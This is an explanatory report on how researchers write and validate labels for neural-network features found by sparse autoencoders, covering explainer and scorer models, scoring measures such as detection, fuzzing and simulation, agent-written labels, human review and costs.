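# Validating Feature Labels with Automated Scoring and Human Review

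## What a feature label claims

A feature label is a short description, such as "units of measurement", of what one component of a neural network responds to. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, turn their input into long lists of numbers and transform those lists layer by layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how these networks compute their answers, break the lists into simpler components and label each one. One model can yield millions of components, so language models now write and score most of the labels, while people check a small share. Validating a label means checking whether it accurately describes what the component responds to.

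### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The neuron, a single unit of the network that outputs one number, is the obvious component to label. In 2023 OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. One reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

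A feature is a direction or unit inside a network whose activation, a number for how strongly it is present, researchers can measure on any input. A neuron counts as a feature, and so does a weighted combination of neurons. To find useful combinations, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the list of numbers $x$ that the model holds at one token (a word or piece of a word) and rewrites it as a sum:

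$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its non-negative activation, and $b$ is a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping activations small, which pushes most of them to zero. Some SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest activations. There are many more features than entries in $x$, but only a few are active on any one token.

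In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for the Qwen language models, covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B with about 80,000 features per layer, or more than five million in total.

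The SAE is trained without any information about what its features mean. It learns whatever directions help it rebuild the model's activations, and each feature gets an index but no name. *SAGE* (2025) says that researchers have to infer the meaning afterwards.

### The label as a hypothesis

Most labels come from an explainer, a language model that reads activating examples (passages on which the feature is active) and summarises what they share. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) show their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. A scorer, also a language model, then uses the label to predict where the feature is active. A reviewer is a person who judges the feature or its label, and that judgement is called a rating.

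Suppose an explainer reads the first three passages below and writes "units of measurement". All seven passages and their activations are made up.

| Passage, with the measured word in italics | Activation | Fits the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the plank to 40 *centimetres*. | 8.2 | yes |
| Stir in 200 *grams* of flour. | 7.5 | yes |
| The tank holds 60 *litres*. | 6.9 | yes |
| A ticket costs 30 *dollars*. | 0.8 | no |
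| The film lasts three *hours*. | 0 | yes |
| It was minus ten *degrees* outside. | 0 | yes |
| An army *unit* crossed the river. | 0 | no |

The label fits everything the explainer saw. About the other four passages it is a guess, and on three of them the guess is wrong. This is why it helps to treat a label as a hypothesis. Someone who reads "units of measurement" in a list of features may take it to mean any of the following:

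1. The feature is active on units of measurement.
2. It is active on nothing else.
3. It means the same when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active.
4. It has a matching effect on the output, for instance by making the model more likely to write a unit.

These claims can fail separately, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a label matches the inputs that activate a feature. Recall is the share of activating inputs that match the label, and precision is the share of matching inputs that activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron activates only on the first three, so the correct label is "pet".

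| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |

Only "pet" has both perfect precision and perfect recall. "Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating pictures show animals, but it is too broad and also covers pictures that don't activate the neuron. "Dog" is too narrow to cover all three activating pictures, though its precision is perfect because both dogs activate the neuron.

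In the made-up measurement example, three passages both activate the feature and fit the label. Four passages activate the feature in total, so recall is 0.75, and five fit the label, so precision is 0.6. Narrowing the label to "units of length, weight and volume" would raise precision to 1 but leave recall at 0.75, because the passage about dollars still would not fit.

Terms vary between papers. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what this report calls precision (when the feature is on, the concept is usually present) and "sensitivity" for what it calls recall (when the concept is present, the feature is usually on).

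### Where each claim fails

Precision is easier to overlook than recall. A person who looks only at activating examples learns nothing about the inputs on which the feature did not fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example from OpenAI's neuron work, in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" still got a high automated score because the score depended mostly on recall. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

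Even a well-chosen label can fail to predict when a feature activates, because the feature itself may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave a language model a feature's activating examples, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to explain this. People who did not know where a text came from rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature. The 82 features are only about 6% of the group, but the study had excluded rare features and those that need a long passage to activate, so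 the share among all features could well be different.

How specific a feature is to the concept in its label depends heavily on which activation strengths are counted. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, a concept that a program can check character by character. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The label fits 98% of tokens with activations above 5, but only 25% of those on which the feature is barely active.

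Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They list several possible reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or it may separate central cases from related ones. The SAE may have split the concepts imperfectly. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in the weaker activations.

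Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether a feature's meaning shifts with activation strength. They showed a language model five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another tenth, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. With four strong passages and one weak one, the model reached 51%, so strong and weak activations do not look alike. With four weak passages and one strong one, it never beat chance, so the shift is not simply from less to more of one thing.

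How much this matters is debatable. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about vague weak activations, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case for that in their one-layer model, but concede that the argument is not conclusive for larger models. It seems safest to state the range of activations that a label covers. In the measurement example, "units of measurement" describes activations of about 7 and above, and the one weak activation is on a price.

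A claim about how a feature affects the model's output needs different evidence from a claim about what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be used to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on typos in English prose. They took this as evidence that the feature responds to code errors, then raised and lowered its activation to find out what it does. For some features, the effect is easier to describe than the inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it.

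### Features with several meanings

Researchers adopted SAEs largely to avoid polysemantic neurons, but SAEs only partly solve the problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that a large fraction of the random activations of its features, especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic (tied to a single meaning). *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists a feature that is active on the football club Ajax, the warship HMS Ajax and the Ajax of Greek myth. Whether these count as three meanings or one depends on the label, since "the word Ajax" would cover them all.

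*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts a feature's strongly activating passages into five groups and has a language model label each group separately. For a GPT-2 neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly monosemantic, the labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another feature, the model labelled nearly every group "units of time", and a person who labelled the same groups without seeing the model's answers wrote "time measurements". The method always makes five groups, so the evidence for several meanings is how much the five labels differ.

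A label that names only one concept fits a polysemantic feature poorly, because it is either too narrow or too broad. If the measurement feature were equally active on surnames, "units of measurement" would have a recall of about one half, and a label vague enough to cover both would have almost no precision. "Units of measurement, or surnames" would be awkward but correct.

### Is the feature interpretable, and is the label right?

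A low score for a label has at least two possible causes. The feature may have no meaning a person could understand, in which case no label would score well. Or the feature may be clear and the label wrong, as would happen if the explainer saw the measurement feature only in recipes and wrote "cooking". Tian and colleagues point out a version of this problem specific to SAEs. When a text fits the label but the feature does not activate, the label may be inaccurate, or the feature may be failing on inputs that should activate it.

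Testing whether a feature is interpretable is different from testing whether its label is right. Paulo and Belrose test interpretability without using labels. They show a person four passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask which is the intruder. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so many features are interpretable regardless of how they are labeled. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits in a few words. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), reviewers read a label and two similar texts and pick the text that activates the feature, so their success depends on the label.

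Mixing up the questions causes practical problems. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a search inside a language model for features that separate high-scoring from low-scoring summaries. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, had labels for 113 of them. Few of these labels related to summary quality, and many were about numbers and code. One small language model had written all the labels from each feature's top activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active. The features may really track numbers and code, or the labels may miss what the features track, and reading more labels would not settle which is true.

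### Why both a scorer and reviewers

People cannot review every feature. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of Qwen3.5-27B's five million features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 80 years. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a language model can write a million labels for $200.

An automated score has to be checked against something, but no list of true features exists for a real model such as Claude or Qwen. Researchers can have such a list only when they build the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with synthetic data containing 16,384 known features, so researchers can count how often an SAE feature fires together with the true feature it matches best. For real models, they rely on human judgement instead. Paulo and Belrose call it the gold standard, and accept language models as evaluators only to the extent that their judgements correlate strongly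 with people's. Human reviewers can still be wrong, because they see only a few passages per feature and can be misled by the same broad label that misleads an automated scorer.

Researchers first choose examples and have an explainer write a label. A scorer then tests the label, and control runs show how much of the score is due to the label. Reviewers judge a sample of the features, and researchers compare these ratings with the scores. Researchers then use interventions to test the features' effect on the output, and report which of the four claims the evidence supports.

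## Choosing examples and writing a candidate label

To write labels, researchers usually run a large sample of text through the model and record each feature's activation on every token. For each feature, they then choose some passages where it was active, mark the active tokens, and ask an explainer what the passages have in common. The explainer usually has no other information about the feature.

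### From raw text to a label

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is a good example, although its models date from 2024. They ran 10 million tokens from a public text dataset through Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B.

Earlier prompts listed one token per line with its activation beside it, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline. Paulo and colleagues keep each passage whole, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and list the activation strengths underneath. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the marked phrases include "over the moon", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The prompt also includes instructions to be concise, ignore uninformative passages and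 not list several possible interpretations. The last instruction keeps labels short, but it also makes the explainer more likely to give a single description when a feature has several meanings.

Paulo and colleagues compared settings mainly with two automated scores. Detection measures whether a scorer can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature, and fuzzing measures whether it can identify when the marked tokens are the active ones. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. Most settings made little difference. Going from 10 passages to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and using 60 did not raise it further. Having the explainer reason step by step did not help. A smaller explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse at 0.70, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 0.75, as did labels that people wrote for 100 of the features. Either these labels are about equally good,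 or the scores don't capture the differences between them.

### Top examples or the whole range

The explainer can take only a few dozen passages, but a feature may be active on thousands. The sample can be the top activating examples, or it can be drawn from the whole activation range, either at random or in equal numbers from each decile (a tenth of the activating passages, ranked by strength).

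In the made-up measurement example, an explainer that was also given "30 dollars" might write "amounts of something" instead of "units of measurement". The broader label covers the weak activation, but it also fits far more text on which the feature does not activate.

Paulo and colleagues compared these options on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

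| Passages shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Drawing examples from the whole range helps a little on average, but the differences between features are much larger. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83 for top examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 for deciles. Top examples scored slightly higher on a third measure, the similarity between the label's text and the passages.

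Accuracy falls from the strongest decile to the weakest for every kind of label, but it falls further for labels written from top examples, a difference the averages don't show. Those labels have higher precision, because they are better at ruling out passages on which the feature is inactive, but lower recall. Researchers who write labels from top examples and also score them on top examples would miss the drop, and Paulo and colleagues note that doing both is common practice.

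A label based only on top examples can be too narrow, but sampling the whole activation range can make it too vague. From top examples, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The feature also activated more weakly on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a label written from the whole range mentioned these. That label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and a label describing this scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This label fits almost any English sentence and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

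It's hard to know in advance whether weaker activations will reveal a pattern missing from the top examples, as they did for the buffer feature, or hide the pattern, as they did for the food feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *Automating Interpretability with Agents* that the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, look much noisier than the top ones. A label written only from top examples therefore describes a small and unusually tidy part of what the feature does.

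Recent studies tend to sample examples from a feature's whole activation range or combine such a sample with the top-activating examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical pipeline as sampling examples from across the activation distribution and asking for a label of 10 to 20 tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. It takes the passages for writing and scoring labels from separate sets of articles, so a label can't score well just by describing text the explainer has already read.

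### What the examples leave out

Some features are hard to label from any selection of short passages. A 32-token passage is about two sentences long, so if a feature were active on the answer to a question asked two pages earlier, the explainer would get 40 apparently unrelated fragments. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on such features and leave them to future work. They found that small changes to the passage length made little difference to scores, but this is weak evidence about features that need several hundred tokens of context.

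Rare features are also hard to label because they provide few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 30% of the features were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. The 256-token windows explain some of this, since only 5% were never active with windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. On a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, the share that was never active fell to 1%, even with the short windows. A feature that seems dead in one sample may therefore activate on other text or in longer windows. Rare features are more common in larger SAEs. In a 16,000-feature version, only about 10% of the features were active fewer than 200 times.

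Examples can miss some of the inputs that activate a feature, even one that is frequently active. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by feeding Gemma 2 2B almost every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. For one feature, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly showed the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of those examples, including "Nel" and "Nella", Italian for "in the". But scanning single tokens misses activations that depend on context. Another feature did not activate on any of the roughly 256,000 tokens alone, but 39 of them activated it when they followed "Despite".

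The explainer also usually doesn't see how a feature affects the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels for 50 features by hand and judged that seven features were really about predicting the next word, which their labels didn't mention.

### Is the explainer or the feature at fault?

In the same check, 19 of the 50 labels failed in some way. Besides the seven that missed an output effect, another seven covered the wrong range of inputs, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. A better explainer could fix many of these failures, but it couldn't help with a feature that has no coherent pattern.

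*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a visual tool for making this distinction. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each sorted a small number by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features, lowest and highest count among the three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | 7,319–8,403 |
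| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

Missed syntax and missed context come from the explainer. One of the factually wrong labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u", would count as missed syntax. If the measurement feature were active only in recipes, the label "units of measurement" would miss context. The other two failures come from the SAE. A reviewer can see incoherent splitting only by comparing features. In the study, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which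 had its own feature, and each label looked fine by itself.

To find the source of a failure, Kim and colleagues compare the examples with labels from three different explainers. The method needs no special software:

1. Read activating examples from the whole range and write down any pattern before looking at the labels.
2. Compare that pattern with the labels from several explainers.
3. If the examples share a word form, topic or tone that none of the labels mentions, the explainers missed it.
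4. If you can't find a pattern and the explainers disagree with one another, the feature is probably noisy.

The order matters because a plausible label can influence what a person sees in the examples. One of the three researchers read the labels first and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to this effect. The fourth step is the least certain because a feature that needs long context, or whose meaning lies in its effect on the output, would also look noisy in short passages. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which involves no label, is a useful extra check.

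All three researchers put 43–46% of the features under noisy activation, far more than under the two explainer faults combined. These figures suggest that better prompts would fix only a small share of the failures, but they are uncertain because nearly all the verdicts came from the classifiers, which were not very accurate. Kim and colleagues checked the classifiers' verdicts and the researchers' own judgements against 233 features that one author had judged with help from a language model. Averaged over the five categories, the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1, were 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers. The 233 features were unusually hard, so the classifiers may do better on the rest. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a meaning in their output, may belong in a separate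 category from noisy activation.

A rule that sorted features by fixed thresholds on their automated scores recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained. In their sessions, the three researchers caught 67–87% of them. A stricter threshold might have caught more, but a passing score was weak evidence that a feature had a coherent meaning.

### Labels written by agents

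An agent, a language model that can run experiments and decide what to try next, can check its own guess at a label, unlike an explainer that only reads a fixed set of passages. *SAGE*, which appeared in its final form in March 2026, describes an agent that uses GPT-5. The agent starts with a feature's ten top activating examples and proposes several hypotheses. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs that text through the model and reads the activation. It then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text. When it has settled every hypothesis or run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a label.

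One feature had a Neuronpedia label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature's label was about locks and synchronisation in software. The agent confirmed that code in several languages activated it and that "He turned the lock on the door" did not. Top activating examples alone could not have settled either point, because they don't include similar text that fails to activate the feature.

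How much this improves labels on average depends on the measure. *SAGE* covers 120 features in three models. When a language model wrote new sentences from the labels, 59% of the sentences based on the agent's labels strongly activated the feature, compared with 30% for one-pass labels. The gain was smaller when the labels were used to predict activations in existing text. Liu and colleagues' agent raised the score of its own first labels from 82.1% to 91.4% by revising them. That score combines how often text that fits the label activates the feature and how often near misses don't. Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from their agent over one-pass labels on an average of detection, fuzzing and text similarity scores.

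| Study | Measure | One-pass label | Agent's label | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | New sentences that activate the feature | 30% | 59% | 120 |
| *SAGE* | Correlation of predicted and real activations | 0.64 | 0.71 | 120 |
| Liu and colleagues | New text and near misses | 82.1% | 91.4% | 100 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Average of three scores on existing text | 83.8% | 81.6% | 27 |

The two largest gains are on tests that closely resemble how the agents revise labels, by writing text from a label and checking whether it activates the feature. Such tests are good at catching labels that are too broad but worse at catching labels that leave something out, because the test text comes from the label itself. For the feature whose Neuronpedia examples mostly showed "the", the agent's most specific label was about Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", and it got a perfect score even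 though it doesn't mention "the".

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised label beat the one-pass label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. This is weak evidence that revision helps, because each feature had one original label and four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 83% on only 60 features, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the chance level, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. Individual revisions can still be clear improvements. For example, the agent found that a feature labeled as being about knowledge, technology and troubleshooting responded to informal French.

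The scores may also hide some real improvements. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers write labels by hand, using the same kinds of experiments as the agent. These labels averaged only 67.6%, the lowest of the three methods. For one feature, the one-pass label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a researcher's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer struggles to apply labels with several qualifications. Their agent learned little from this kind of feedback. In one run, it tried to reword a label 45 times and gained 2% without testing anything new. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and the one-pass method. Once an agent or script has chosen a label because of its score, that score is no longer independent evidence, and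 the label needs testing on fresh passages or with a different measure.

The added cost varies widely. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for a one-pass label. With GPT-4o mini, this raises the cost per feature from $0.0002 to $0.006. Liu and colleagues measured about 800,000 tokens per feature when they reran the *SAGE* agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with $200 for Paulo and colleagues' one-pass labels.

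At these prices, it makes more sense to use agents on selected features, especially those that one-pass labels describe badly, than on a whole SAE. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One of those features had looked meaningless to the researchers until an agent found that it was active on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. Some features that seem noisy after one pass may just need more testing.

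## Scoring a label with a language model

The scorer reads the label and some text without seeing the feature's activations. Depending on the task, it predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, or judges whether the label fits a whole passage or a few marked words. A program then compares its answers with the activations recorded from the model.

An invented example shows how much the task matters. The feature is active on the word "for" before a length of time, as in "for forty minutes". The explainer's label, "the word 'for', usually before a purpose or a recipient", has the right word but the wrong context. The table gives the feature's activation on "for" in eight passages, along with plausible answers from a scorer. The true and predicted activations are zero on every other word.

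| Passage | True activation | Simulation: predicted activation | Detection: does the passage fit? | Fuzzing: marked word | Fuzzing: does the mark fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bake the bread for forty minutes. | 8 | 4 | yes | for | yes |
| 2. They lived in Lisbon for years. | 6 | 4 | no | for | yes |
| 3. He slept for almost nine hours. | 6 | 4 | no | for | yes |
| 4. The shop closed for a week. | 4 | 4 | no | for | yes |
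| 5. She bought flowers for her mother. | 0 | 8 | yes | flowers | no |
| 6. This knife is for cutting bread. | 0 | 8 | yes | knife | no |
| 7. Rain fell on the empty street. | 0 | 0 | no | street | no |
| 8. My brother plays the violin badly. | 0 | 0 | no | violin | no |

With these answers, the label scores 0.52 on simulation, 0.38 on detection and a perfect 1 on fuzzing.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation for OpenAI's work on GPT-2 neurons. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the feature is at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's code, which pools the tokens of all passages:

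$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (a_{st} - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (\hat{a}_{st} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the predicted one, and the bars are averages over all tokens. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer's scale doesn't have to match the feature's.

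If each word counts as one token, the eight passages have 48 tokens. The numerator is 80 and the two sums of squares are 140 and 170.7, so $r = 80/\sqrt{140 \times 170.7} = 0.52$. A scorer with the correct label might predict 5 on "for" in the first four passages and 0 everywhere else. These predictions would score 0.97, even though they treat activations of 4 and 8 as equal. Paulo and colleagues also point out that SAE features in general are so rarely active that predicting when they are active accounts for most of the variation, and a label can serve as a yes-or-no classifier.

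Simulation can score broad labels too highly, such as the earlier one that covered every "stop". The size of the error depends on the passages. If the scoring set held only passages 1 to 4, the wrong label's score would rise from 0.52 to 0.97, because the mistakes on passages 5 and 6 would no longer count. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues reported scores on random text and on a mix of top activating and random passages. Random text alone contains too few activations to give a representative sample.

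Researchers can get the predictions in two ways. In the token-by-token version, the scorer writes out its answers, which is slow. In the all-at-once version, the prompt contains the whole passage with every activation marked as unknown. At each of those places, a program reads the probabilities the scorer assigns to the numbers 0 to 10 and averages the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. This needs only one pass and no generated text, but it requires the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which Paulo and colleagues say providers of the leading closed models don't supply.

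GPT-4's labels scored poorly by this measure in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. Chen reports an average score of 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations on 400 of the neurons.

Poor labels only partly explain the low scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating neurons, and many neurons had no simple meaning to describe. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain. These combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search optimised the score directly, so 0.718 is a best case, but it shows that GPT-4 could write and apply a good label when there was something clear to describe.

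In a later comparison on 100 SAE features, Paulo and colleagues found that human labels still scored higher on simulation, with a median of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.29 for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. The three sets scored almost the same on detection and fuzzing. Both comparisons are now out of date because they used explainers from 2023 and 2024.

### Detection and fuzzing

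In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled, unmarked passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is usually the share of correct answers. When the numbers of activating and non-activating passages differ, researchers often use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the two groups. In the example, the scorer is right about passages 1, 7 and 8, so the score is 3/8, or 0.38. That is worse than guessing, because the label describes the uses of "for" on which the feature does not activate.

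Fuzzing works the same way, except that each passage has some tokens marked. The scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. The marks are on the active tokens in the activating passages and on randomly chosen tokens in the others. The scorer gets all eight passages right. It only has to recognise "for" as the word in the label, and the word "usually" allows for the unexpected context. The random marks miss "for" in passages 5 and 6. A mark on either one would probably have produced an error.

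Paulo and colleagues found a real feature with this problem, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The feature is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento (...)". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly accepted the passages when "is" was marked, but without the marks it rejected them and accepted other sentences containing "is" on which the feature was inactive.

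Some fuzzing tests are harder. EleutherAI's first version placed the incorrect marks on inactive tokens inside passages that did activate the feature, so the scorer couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. Llama 3 70B mostly failed to detect the incorrect marks, even though they were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. A fuzzing score therefore means little unless the paper describes where the incorrect marks were placed.

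### Surprisal and embedding scores

Surprisal scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. It measures whether the label makes a passage easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, one trained only to continue text. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, the gain is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the fixed stand-in label "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should produce larger gains on activating passages than on others.

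The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of these gains. This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger gain than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The "for" example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of activating and non-activating passages. If the activating passage had the larger gain in 12 of them, the AUROC would be 12/16 = 0.75.

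Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model converts the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and a program measures how similar each passage's list is to the label's. The score is again an AUROC, calculated from these similarities. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion didn't give significantly higher scores.

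### What scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time.

| Task | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
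| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring is far cheaper, at about $50, because it needs only 4,000 input tokens per feature and a much smaller model. The estimates don't include provider discounts for cached text, which could be large because about 70% of the input tokens for detection are the same in every request.

Scoring a label thoroughly costs much more than writing it. Writing 100,000 one-pass labels would cost about $20, while scoring them by detection would cost $588. For the five million features in the Qwen3.5-27B release, detection would cost about $29,000 at the same rate, and token-by-token simulation would cost about $935,000. Using fewer passages would reduce the cost proportionally. Paulo and colleagues suggest first running a cheap method, such as embedding scoring, to separate features with good labels from those with bad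 ones.

### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues ran all five tasks on the same 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B scored the labels in every task except embedding. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two tasks agree in ranking the labels.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
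| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal depend on recognising the right kind of passage. Detection is closer to embedding than to simulation. The simulation and surprisal rankings are almost unrelated, so a label near the top of one could be anywhere in the other. Of the five methods, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings.

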